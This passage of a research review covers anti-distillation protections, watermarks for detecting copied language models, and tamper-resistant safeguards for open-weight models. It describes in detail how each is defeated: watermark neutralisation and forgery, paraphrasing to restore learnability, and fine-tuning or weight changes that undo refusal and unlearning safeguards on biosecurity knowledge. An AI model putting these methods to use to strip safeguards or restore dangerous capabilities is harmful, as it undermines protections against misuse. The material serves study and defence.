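The company would turn on the odd styles only for users it suspected of distillation, so ordinary customers would get normal answers. The protection therefore depends on a detector, which Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume but don't build. When they perturbed half of the training answers or fewer, students did about as well as with none perturbed, and the damage became clear only at 75%. Unlearnable pictures also fail when too few of the training examples are perturbed.

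Hartman and colleagues describe a method called LADS, which correlates the randomness in answers to similar prompts across different accounts. A trainer who spreads queries over many accounts would then collect less varied data than expected, while individual users would notice no change.

### Trainers who paraphrase

Paraphrasing failed to remove two of these protections. Ma and colleagues put their rewritten traces through Parrot, a 2021 paraphrasing program, before training. The student did even worse than without the paraphrasing, which they attribute to further damage to the structure of the reasoning. Training with KPOD, a method that gives more weight to the informative steps in a trace, also made the student worse.

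Neither trainer was very strong. Parrot rewords sentences but can't work out missing steps, and KPOD was an existing technique for ordinary distillation. If most traces had only a few words left, neither had much text to use. A trainer who studied those traces would probably keep the questions and final answers, have another model write out the reasoning, and discard any reasoning that reached a different answer. Ma and colleagues didn't test this. Their result shows that rewording doesn't restore missing reasoning, but it is weak evidence about a trainer who replaces that reasoning.

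Ngo and Chattopadhyay got a similar result at first, when they used DIPPER, a 2023 program that can reword and reorder whole paragraphs. Students trained on its output still did badly. They then tested a stronger trainer, who used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to rewrite each trace in a plain, consistent tone and drop anything irrelevant. The instruction didn't mention the four styles. Students learned well from the rewritten traces. Some of the styles that had been most harmful became more useful than the others, apparently because their traces were longer and had more detail to keep.

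In the stronger test, the rewriter was slightly larger than the teacher and much larger than most of the students, so it may have added knowledge as well as tidying the text. The researchers told it not to add or recompute anything, but they don't report how well students did when learning from the rewriter alone. This hardly matters to someone training a copy, because the rewriter was free to download and the traces became usable either way. The results of the paraphrasing tests therefore mostly reflect how weak the paraphrasers were, and much better open models are available now.

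### Training further after distillation

All the tests so far measured the student straight after distillation, but a rival building a serious model would probably train it further. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the next step would be reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems itself and training makes its correct attempts more likely. This requires problems with checkable answers, but it doesn't require a teacher.

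Distillation and reinforcement learning work well together. In one test, a Llama model with 3 billion weights averaged 20% on three sets of maths problems after distillation, 24% after reinforcement learning and 31% after both. Distillation increases the number of problems a model can solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then helps it solve those problems more reliably. This suggests that the effect of a perturbation might not last, because as long as the student has picked up some correct methods, reinforcement learning can strengthen them and suppress the mistakes it learned from the perturbed traces.

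Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original level. The main student was a Qwen model with half a billion weights. They repeated the two milder settings with a Llama student and a larger teacher. These are average accuracies over the three sets of problems:

| Traces used for distillation | Qwen, before reinforcement learning | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
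|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Unprotected | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Teacher's accuracy cut by 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Teacher's accuracy cut by 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Teacher's accuracy cut by 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% | Not tested | Not tested |

For the Qwen student, the two milder settings produced gaps of 3 and 7 points, which disappeared after reinforcement learning. The strongest setting left a gap of 6 points, but its teacher was also nearly useless to customers.

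However, the paper's title goes further than these results support. The Qwen student reached 40.3% with reinforcement learning and no distillation, and only 40.6% with unprotected traces. Distillation gave almost no benefit for the protection to remove, so the protection's failure to remove any is weak evidence. The best support for the title comes from Minerva, one of the three sets, where students trained on unprotected or mildly perturbed traces all scored about 39%, compared with 37% without distillation.

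The Llama test is more informative because distillation helped there, by nearly 4 points after reinforcement learning. Both Llama students trained on perturbed traces finished below the one that had never seen the teacher, and during reinforcement learning they fell further behind the student trained on unprotected traces. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that the protection can work in some cases, but suggest that these students may simply have had a worse teacher. Comparing them with students of an unperturbed but equally inaccurate teacher, such as one run at a high temperature, would help settle this.

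They also doubt that any company would accept even a 10% loss of accuracy, roughly the smallest loss that noticeably harmed the Llama student after distillation. This objection is stronger than the claim that reinforcement learning undoes the perturbation. It also fits the GSM8K results from *The Distillation Game*, where the teacher lost about as much accuracy as the adaptive trainer's student. Neither group combined reweighting with reinforcement learning, but a determined trainer could.

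### Summaries in place of full traces

The most widely used protection is simpler than any of these. Several leading companies hide the full reasoning trace and show customers a summary along with the answer. Javaheri and colleagues tested whether this keeps a rival from learning how the model reasons, using summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6.

Their trainer had a weak open model expand each summary and answer into a plausible full trace, then trained the student on the result. The new trace only had to be about as useful for learning as the hidden one, not match it. They first tried this on an open teacher whose full traces they could see. After distillation alone, students trained on the expanded summaries did worse than students trained on the real traces, but after reinforcement learning, the two groups did essentially the same on the harder problems.

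The outcome was similar for the two commercial models for which they could make the same comparison. They had no full traces from Gemini. To check that the improvement came from the summaries, they also trained a student on traces that the weak model had written without seeing the summaries. That student did no better on hard problems than one trained with reinforcement learning alone.

Summaries did offer a little protection. Students trained on expanded summaries from GPT-5 mini and Gemini lost some accuracy on the easier GSM8K problems. With the open teacher, a small gap appeared on the harder problems after a second round of training. Summaries also keep private details in the hidden reasoning, such as passwords, from reaching the customer. They make the trainer do extra work, but little compared with reinforcement learning.

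Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a company can't prevent copying by altering individual answers, because the information that helps a customer also helps a student model. Leaving steps out of a proof, for example, makes it harder both to learn from and to follow. They consider detecting patterns across many queries more promising. TARS is an attempt to find sentences that student models need but readers don't. So far there is little evidence that such sentences exist, and the protections that held up best against student models also removed the most from the answers.

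The evidence against these protections has limits too. Javaheri and colleagues ran reinforcement learning only on students with up to 3 billion weights, and only on maths, where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning may do less to repair a student's legal analysis or writing, which have no simple check. Allouah and colleagues also cite work by Libon and colleagues in which conclusions about antidistillation sampling changed with the number of queries and the kind of access the trainer had. A rival that can afford few queries might therefore gain little from perturbed answers, even if a large laboratory could recover most of what it wanted.

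## Can a watermark expose a copied model, and does it survive retraining?

A company that can't stop a rival from training on its model's answers may still be able to show that the rival did so. An anti-distillation watermark is a statistical pattern in the text of the company's model, the teacher, that the company can later look for in a model trained on that text, the student.

### How a text watermark works

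A language model often has several good candidates for the next token, and a watermark uses a secret key to influence which one it picks. In KGW, a widely tested scheme from 2023, a program combines the key with the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens before the model chooses. The lists change with the preceding tokens, so readers notice no pattern, but anyone with the key can recompute the lists and count the green tokens.

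If green tokens make up a share *γ* of the vocabulary, they should make up about the same share of any text written without the key. For a text of *T* tokens, *g* of them green, the detection statistic is

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √( *γ*(1 − *γ*)*T* )

The score *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds its expected value. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a text of 1,000 tokens contains 560 green ones. The expected count is 500 and the standard deviation is √250, or about 15.8, so *z* is about 3.8. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 13,500 tries. The same 56% in a text of 100 tokens gives a *z* of only 1.2, which is unremarkable. A student usually inherits a weaker bias. If only 51% of its tokens were green, the company would need about 36,000 tokens to reach 3.8.

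SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, draws several candidates according to the model's ordinary probabilities, without raising any scores, and uses the key to decide a knockout tournament between them. New Claude models use a version of this method because the EU AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), so any use against distillation is a by-product.

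### Why a student inherits the mark

A student model trained on a teacher model's text picks up the teacher's word preferences, such as favouring certain words after "the", along with the grammar and the facts. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that models can learn to write watermarked text this way, but lose the watermark when fine-tuned on ordinary text. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that the inherited trace can reveal with high confidence whether someone fine-tuned a model on a watermarked model's outputs.

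The trace is much stronger when fewer preceding tokens determine the lists. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, trained a Llama student with 7 billion weights on 200,000 answers from a marked teacher, then tested a million tokens of the student's writing. When one preceding token determined KGW's lists, the p-value, the probability that unmarked text would look at least as marked by chance, was around 10⁻²⁵³⁷. With two tokens it was around 10⁻²³, and with three it was 0.14, which is no evidence of a mark. Longer combinations of tokens occur too rarely for the student to learn the preference attached to each one. SynthID-Text left no detectable trace even when it used only two preceding tokens.

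Inheriting the mark doesn't seem to hurt the student. *TextSeal* (2026), which describes another watermark, reports that students trained on marked maths traces did about as well as those trained on unmarked traces.

### Removing the mark

Pan and colleagues tested three ways a trainer could remove the watermark. The first two paraphrased the teacher's answers with DIPPER before training, and the second also steered DIPPER away from the tokens the watermark seemed to favour. The third, neutralisation, corrected the student's word choices as it generated text and left the training data unchanged.

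The last two methods need an estimate of the secret lists, which the trainer can get without the key. The trainer takes all the training passages that end in the same token, such as "the", and compares the student's average predictions before and after training. The watermark's preference shows up in this comparison because it is the same after every "the", while what the student has learned about the subject varies from passage to passage and mostly averages out. To neutralise the mark, the trainer subtracts this preference from the student's scores each time the student chooses a token.

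These are the results for KGW with one preceding token. MT-Bench rates a model's written answers out of 10, and the student scored 2.64 before distillation:

| Trainer's method | p-value from 30,000 tokens | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 3.99 |
| Ordinary paraphrasing | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.40 |
| Targeted paraphrasing | 0.74 | 2.94 |
| Neutralisation | 0.012 | 4.02 |

Across all the watermark settings, ordinary paraphrasing lowered the MT-Bench score by 15% to 32% and targeted paraphrasing by 26% to 51%. Neutralisation never lowered the score by more than 5%. It also took under four hours to prepare, while either kind of paraphrasing took more than 30.

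Pan and colleagues conclude that neutralisation removes the mark thoroughly, but some of it seems to have survived in their own results, where the p-value fell from 0.10 to 0.01 as the sample grew from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens. If the trend continued, 100,000 tokens would give a *z* of about 4, and a company could easily buy that much text from a rival's public service. Neutralisation also works only while the trainer controls how the student generates text, and the mark would still be in any weights the trainer published.

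CDG-KD, a method from Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified attacks to large language model watermarks*, tries to produce clean weights:

1. Train one student on the marked answers and another on paraphrased versions, which carry a weaker mark.
2. Generate new text by exaggerating the difference between the two, scoring each token by (1 + *β*) log *P*_weak − *β* log *P*_strong. *P*_weak and *P*_strong are the probabilities from the students with the weaker and stronger marks, and *β* sets the degree of exaggeration.
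3. Train a fresh student on that text.

For KGW with one preceding token, this raised the median p-value of the student's outputs from 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.25. For one version of SynthID-Text, it raised the p-value only from 0.0008 to 0.008.

Yi and colleagues say that the student keeps its general ability, but in that KGW test it lost most of its gain on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. Distillation had raised its score from 38% to 45%, and removing the watermark brought it back to 38%. Its maths score hardly changed, but it was below 5% with or without removal, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether a trainer could remove the watermark from a student that had learned to reason well without harming that ability.

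### Fingerprints and planted facts

KGW raises every green token's score by the same amount, including tokens that would make no sense in the sentence. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, favour the green tokens that a student is most likely to absorb. They adapt Savani and colleagues' antidistillation sampling, but choose tokens that would make a surrogate write more green tokens after training, where the original method made it worse at the task. With an approximation that avoids computing gradients, the adjustment to each token's score is proportional to

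Δ(token) = *q*(token) · ( *G*(token) − *L* )

Here *q* is the surrogate's probability for the token, *G* is 1 for green tokens and 0 for red ones, and *L* is the total probability of all green tokens. Suppose the surrogate gives two green tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and a red one 0.3. Then *L* is 0.7 and the adjustments are +0.15, +0.06 and −0.21. A green token whose surrogate probability is near zero gets almost no boost.

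On GSM8K, this fingerprint exposed 55% of students from their text alone and flagged none of 100 unmarked students. KGW exposed 24% at a similar teacher accuracy. That accuracy was only about 67%, while other groups measured 87% to 90% for the same teacher without protection. Few companies would accept such a loss for all their customers. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only answers to suspicious requests, but the fingerprint weakens as the marked share of the student's training data falls. They did not test paraphrasing or any other attempt to remove the fingerprint.

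Ma and colleagues' trace rewriting, which can make students worse, can also plant a watermark by adding a meaningless equation, such as "x137 = 666", to 10% of the traces. The company can then prompt a suspect model with "x137 =" and see whether it answers 666. With five prompts, they detected the mark in 100% of attempts on one student, 98% on another and 55% on a third. Twenty prompts raised the lowest figure to 99%. Five prompts produced no false alarms, while 20 produced a 2% false alarm rate on one of the three models.

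They also tested three trainers who tried to remove the mark. One deleted the three tokens on each side of every equals sign, one paraphrased the traces with Parrot, and one used CDG-KD. All three trainers' students were worse at maths, especially the one trained on traces with deleted tokens, and the mark remained detectable. Paraphrasing even made it easier to detect, perhaps because it reinforced the link between the two halves of the equation.

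Ma and colleagues conclude from this that any change strong enough to hide the mark would also ruin the reasoning. That goes too far, because deleting text around every equals sign damages most calculations, and CDG-KD targets word statistics rather than planted facts. A trainer could ask a good language model to drop anything irrelevant to the problem, and "x137 = 666" would stand out in a question about selling clips. Ngo and Chattopadhyay's rewriter had a similar instruction, and students learned well from its output. Ma and colleagues assumed that the trainer didn't know the mark, but a trainer could give this instruction without knowing it.

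### A better test for existing marks

A company can also improve the test without changing the mark. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) compare the suspect's writing with text the teacher produces under the real key and under 999 decoy keys. For each set of text, they compute the average gradient that would make a small clean model more likely to write it. They then remove the directions that unmarked models share, which mostly reflect the task, and rank the keys by how closely their gradients match the suspect's. If the real key ranks first out of 1,000, the p-value is 0.001.

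They trained 1,200 student models of 24 designs on maths traces. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their test detected 79% of students when the watermark used its shortest window of preceding tokens, while an earlier test based on counting favoured tokens detected 29%. With the longest window, their test detected 45% and the earlier one 1.3%. Most of the students their test missed had not learned much maths.

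After further training with reinforcement learning, the new test still detected every student at a 5% false-positive rate. Supervised training on other data was much more effective at hiding the mark. When students that had learned from the shortest-window watermark were trained on general reasoning traces, the new test flagged only 3% of them, no better than chance, and their accuracy on GSM8K rose by about five points. The earlier test still caught 39%. A test on the weights, using the trainer's own distillation traces, caught 92%, so the mark was still there but hardly affected what the students wrote. A trainer might do this kind of further training without intending to hide anything.

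Some trainers use a stronger model only to grade their student's answers, so there is no teacher text to watermark. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Radioactive Feedback*, put the watermark in the grades instead. Their grader adds or subtracts 5% of the grading scale depending on whether an acceptable answer uses a chosen style or method, and the student learns this preference through reinforcement learning. They detected all eight marked models in their main audit and flagged none of 40 unrelated ones.

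### Which trainers remain untested

Pan and colleagues found that mixing answers from several companies' models dilutes the marks from older watermarking schemes. When half the training data came from a KGW teacher and half from a SynthID-Text teacher, the p-value for KGW rose from 10⁻²⁸ to 10⁻⁸, and the one for SynthID-Text rose from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003. Both marks were still detectable, but they became harder to find as the number of teachers grew, while the student's MT-Bench score stayed about the same.

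Nobody seems to have tested the 2026 designs on students trained on output from several marked teachers, but Chang and colleagues mixed marked and unmarked traces from the same teacher. With the longest window, their test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the data was marked, and detected over 90% of students when at least 75% was. Xu and colleagues and Ma and colleagues tested students only immediately after supervised training, so it is unclear whether their marks survive reinforcement learning.

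Stronger rewriting is another gap in the testing. *Asking Back* (2026) marks how the teacher interacts with users instead of which words it picks. It tests paraphrases of the users' prompts but not of the teacher's replies, which a trainer would be more likely to rewrite. Watermarks also haven't been tested against Allouah and colleagues' trainer, who gives more weight to the most useful traces. This weighting might weaken a mark if the marked traces are less useful, or strengthen it if they are more useful.

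### Why detection faces a different test

Unlike a perturbation meant to prevent learning, a watermark can succeed even when the student model gets the full benefit of the teacher's answers. Some trace of the watermark must survive, and someone must be able to act on it by enforcing a contract, going to court or blocking an account.

Timing can also favour the protector, who can keep improving the test after the student is finished. Chang and colleagues' method works on watermarks that companies already use. On students of a teacher marked with SynthID-Text, again with the longest window, it detected 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 8% for the earlier test. A trainer who has published the student's weights can't take them back when a better test appears, but one who runs the student privately can still retrain or replace it.

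Without the key, a trainer also can't be sure that a removal method has worked. That uncertainty may shrink, because Anthropic plans to offer a detection service for its watermark, and a trainer could use the service to check the student's text.

### False accusations and access to the suspect

A company that tests 500 unrelated models at a false-positive rate of 1% should expect to flag about five. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, an older watermark based on synonyms had a far higher rate, with false alarms in 76% to 80% of attempts with five prompts and in nearly all attempts with 20. To guard against false alarms, Xu and colleagues use a deliberately cautious formula for the p-value, exp(−2*n*(*g* − *γ*)²), where *g* is now the green share of tokens and *n* the number of contexts tested. For 56% green tokens in 1,000 contexts, it gives 0.0007, about ten times the value from the *z* statistic.

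Even a sound result shows only that marked text influenced the student. The trainer may have bought a dataset without knowing where it came from, or scraped web pages where other people had posted a chatbot's answers. Anthropic's watermark doesn't identify the user who requested the text, so the company would need other evidence, such as its own records, to show who collected it.

Attackers can also forge marks. Yi and colleagues reversed the formula in CDG-KD to strengthen the inherited mark instead of removing it. One resulting student complied with 95% of harmful requests, compared with 6% for the teacher, and its answers carried a stronger mark than those of an ordinary student. Anyone relying on the watermark might blame the teacher's developer for the student's answers. Someone could similarly add marked text to a public dataset to incriminate a company that trains on it.

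How much a company can prove depends on its access to the suspected model. If the weights are public, the company can read the probability of each green token directly, which Xu and colleagues expect to be more efficient than sampling text. The test that detected 92% of the retrained students also required the exact traces used for distillation, which an outside investigator wouldn't normally have.

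With access to text alone, Chang and colleagues needed about a million tokens per suspect, and their questions had to match what the student model had copied. With the shortest window and a false-positive rate of 1%, they detected all the student models trained on maths by asking problems like the ones used in distillation. They detected only 14% of the same models with simpler school problems, and 5% with programming questions. Code is also hard to watermark because a watermark requires free choices between words, and code allows fewer of them. Anthropic says that code generally carries less of its watermark than other text.

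## What happens when resistance to learning is built into a model's weights?

A company that sells access to a language model can filter requests, block accounts and withdraw the model. It gives up these controls when it publishes the weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it privately and train it further, and the company can't recall the copies. A tamper-resistant safeguard is meant for models released this way. It is trained into the weights so that further training can't easily give the model an unwanted capability, such as specialist knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

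Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but a few steps of fine-tuning can undo this (each step adjusts the weights once, after a small batch of examples). Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, hasn't lasted much longer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that other researchers had consistently undone the existing techniques within several hundred steps.

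Many of the tests use WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert background knowledge but contain nothing dangerous themselves. Random guessing scores 25%, so a good safeguard should keep the model's score near 25% even after someone trains it further, without making the model worse at other subjects.

### Training against simulated tampering

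In *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed training models to resist harmful adaptation. They used meta-learning, which adjusts a model's weights according to how the model responds to further training. They aimed to increase the computation, data and skill that a harmful use would require, and expected developers to combine the method with access controls.

Representation noising (RepNoise), a 2024 method, pushes the numbers a model computes at every layer towards random noise when the model reads a harmful question and answer, so that later training has little to build on. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) write in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that the method's designers reported a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The designers acknowledged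 that some training settings could break the protection.

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, uses meta-learning on a modern chatbot. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, describe a procedure with an inner loop of simulated tampering and an outer loop of correction:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal representation of the restricted subject.
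2. In the inner loop, fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps on restricted text, as a trainer might.
3. Measure how well the safeguard held in the tampered copy, and compute the change in weights that would have made it hold better.
4. In the outer loop, apply that change to the original model, along with a correction that preserves its performance on ordinary text.
5. Repeat this 750 times with different simulated attacks.

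The whole procedure minimises

*λ*_TR · (average over attacks of *L*_TR( attack(*θ*) )) + *λ*_retain · *L*_retain(*θ*)

Here *θ* is the model's weights and attack(*θ*) is the weights after tampering. *L*_TR is high when the safeguard has failed, *L*_retain is high when ordinary performance has suffered, and the two *λ*s set how much each loss counts. Working back through all 64 steps of each attack would take too much computation, so Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. This lets them apply a correction computed on the tampered copy directly to the original.

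The choice of *L*_TR mattered a great deal. Training the model to maximize the attacker's loss taught it to make that loss spike for the first few steps, after which the attack recovered. Rewarding the tampered copy for spreading its predictions evenly over many tokens worked better, and eventually held back the simulated attacks from start to finish.

They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives average scores, with an earlier unlearning method called RMU for comparison:

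| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | Other subjects, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

RMU lost nearly all its effect, while TAR kept most of its effect. TAR also lowered the model's scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 points, which would put off many developers. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that it was less reliable against forms of fine-tuning that use less compute and against some settings they hadn't simulated. A version designed to protect refusals did much less well, with 64% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeding after tampering, compared with 73% for the ordinary model.

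### What happened when others repeated the tests

Qi and colleagues reran the original tests on the protected models that both teams had released. For RepNoise, they changed only the order of the training examples, which the original code had never shuffled. They ran each attack five times, and at two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

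TAR's results also depended on chance. Its designers reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biosecurity score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues got similar results in some runs, but for each of the three attacks, the best of five runs scored above 60%, close to the score of the model without a safeguard. The best run matters because a trainer can repeat an attack and keep the best result.

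Other small changes altered the outcome. The attacks became more reliable when the researchers replaced the designers' training code with a widely used public library, and a slightly different training schedule defeated TAR consistently. Even without further training, the first TAR model they tested went from a score of about 25% to more than 45% when they put the questions in the chatbot's normal conversation format and read its full answers. TAR's designers had fixed this in a second release, but that model responded badly to harmless biology questions.

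Qi and colleagues traced some of TAR's apparent strength to unstable training. In attacks that failed, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps, and the updates were probably large enough to damage the whole model. Tamirisa and colleagues had rejected one version of *L*_TR for producing a similar early spike, so their final version may not have fully fixed the problem.

Neither method seems to have removed the knowledge. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's willingness to answer harmful questions. Training the TAR model on biology text that its designers had chosen as safe to keep restored most of its biosecurity score. The researchers argue that training on unrelated data couldn't bring back knowledge that had been removed. The evidence from TAR is slightly less clear, because general biology might help a model work out some answers, but that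 would hardly explain such a large recovery.

They also object to reporting an average over attacks. The version of the TAR paper they examined listed 28 attacks, of which 20 were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. Both teams found that a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute largely broke the safeguard, but only two of the attacks used it, so it hardly affected the average.

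Qi and colleagues recommend that designers state exactly which changes a safeguard should withstand, test it with attacks designed for it, repeat the tests with different random seeds, and report the worst result and any side effects. They compare this with the ratings on burglar-resistant safes, one of which means only that a safe will resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A safeguard with a narrow claim can still be useful if, for example, it stops a company from accidentally removing a model's refusals when it fine-tunes the model on its own documents.

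Designers still report stronger resistance than outside testers find. *TamperBench* (2026) cites a finding that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best methods last several hundred. It provides a common set of attacks for comparing safeguards. *TamperTest* measures a model throughout fine-tuning, whereas most tests measure it only at the start and end.

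### Leaving the knowledge out of training

If unlearning mostly hides what a model knows, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with text related to biological threats and some without it.

A program first checked each document against a list of specialist terms, compiled by a language model from about 24,000 documents on the subject. This check flagged fewer than 10% of the training documents. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, including many harmless biology texts. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final phase of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training.

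The researchers also had to fix the WMDP biology test, because a model can score 46% without knowing any biology by always choosing the longest answer. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model judges each answer separately and can't compare them.

Filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the harder version and showed no loss on general knowledge. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of specialist text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Those safeguards used circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's internal processing of a subject. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats, so by Qi and colleagues' standard the knowledge was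 missing.

Filtering a model's training data offers little protection when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore make up for much of what it never learned. Adding circuit breaking made filtered models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defenses held up when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. They point out that a person who can find the right document could read it without the model's help, so the extra danger may be small. That is less reassuring if the model can combine many documents that the person wouldn't understand.

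Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other groups removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing such text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be rude or obliging without precise knowledge, whereas a scientific fact comes from a small number of documents that a developer can leave out. They also taught models false biology to try to slow relearning further, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

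### Newer filters and the cost of relearning

Several groups extended this work in 2026, mostly using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases instead of the whole documents that O'Brien and colleagues had removed, which leaves more of the surrounding biology in place. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth.

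The 7,000-fold figure measures how little medicine the model originally learned. Teaching it medicine afterwards is much easier than you might expect from that figure, because the model already knows the language and a good deal of related science. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering was about ten times more robust to fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then used some of it as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step that made it worse at predicting these medical documents. To measure resistance, they counted how many tokens of medical articles each model needed before it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model:

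| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering and RMU | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

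With suppression, the largest model needed about 20 times as much training to relearn. Suppression also had more effect as the models grew, while unlearning with RMU did not. But relearning still took only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the tokens in that model's original training. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token, a modern data-centre GPU would process them in less than a minute. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that every method failed after a small amount of training.

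Measuring relearning by how well a model predicts medical articles may make it look easier than it is, since the model can improve partly by picking up the articles' style. After much longer fine-tuning, the suppressed models still did worse on medical exam questions than the document-filtered ones, but by then they did no worse than the token-filtered ones.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict missing parts of proteins, leaving all viral proteins and their close relatives out of the training data. This made the models worse on viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on others. Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. At $4 an hour for a GPU, this cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model, which had 3 billion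 weights. At the same rate, it would cost about $15 for a model with 650 million weights and a little over $1 for one with 150 million.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step fine-tuning runs would cost about $50 if the trainer already had suitable text.

Resistance may be harder to undo in larger models, though the evidence conflicts. In Maiwald and colleagues' tests, larger protein models had more to recover and needed more data to recover it. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, document filtering alone became slightly easier to undo as models grew. The two studies covered different subjects, and Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of training data, while Glarou and Jaggi gave larger models more. Neither study tested a model close to the size of a leading open model.

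### A challenge to Deep Ignorance

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested the strictest filtered model from Deep Ignorance and its unfiltered counterpart. They trained both on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps. In some runs, they first made a quick change to the weights that left the model's answers the same but altered how fast it learned:

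| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, after the change | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, after a change that slows learning | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The change let the filtered model match the unfiltered one on the training questions. The opposite change made the unfiltered model, which had been trained on all the biology text, learn more slowly than the original filtered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no tamper resistance against a trainer who can make such changes.

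The retest supports a weaker conclusion, that slow learning in one standard attack is poor evidence that knowledge is missing, and that an adaptive trainer can speed up learning with little effort. On new questions, the change closed only about 60% of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. The remaining six points could be chance, since each figure comes from three runs. It is also unclear how much biology the models learned from so little training, since some of the improvement may have come from tricks such as picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues used far more training on scientific text, and nobody has shown that the same change would remove the filtered model's advantage there.

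*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that current safeguards typically fail across the range of changes a trainer can make, and calls on developers to run worst-case fine-tuning tests before release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that OpenAI was the only developer of a leading open model to have reported such tests, for gpt-oss.

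### Does the trainer still move last?

Someone who publishes model weights or posts a cloaked photograph can't change the copies already released, while a trainer can wait for a better way around the protection. RepNoise and TAR, like cloaks, leave the valuable material in place and make it harder to use, so one later discovery can expose every copy.

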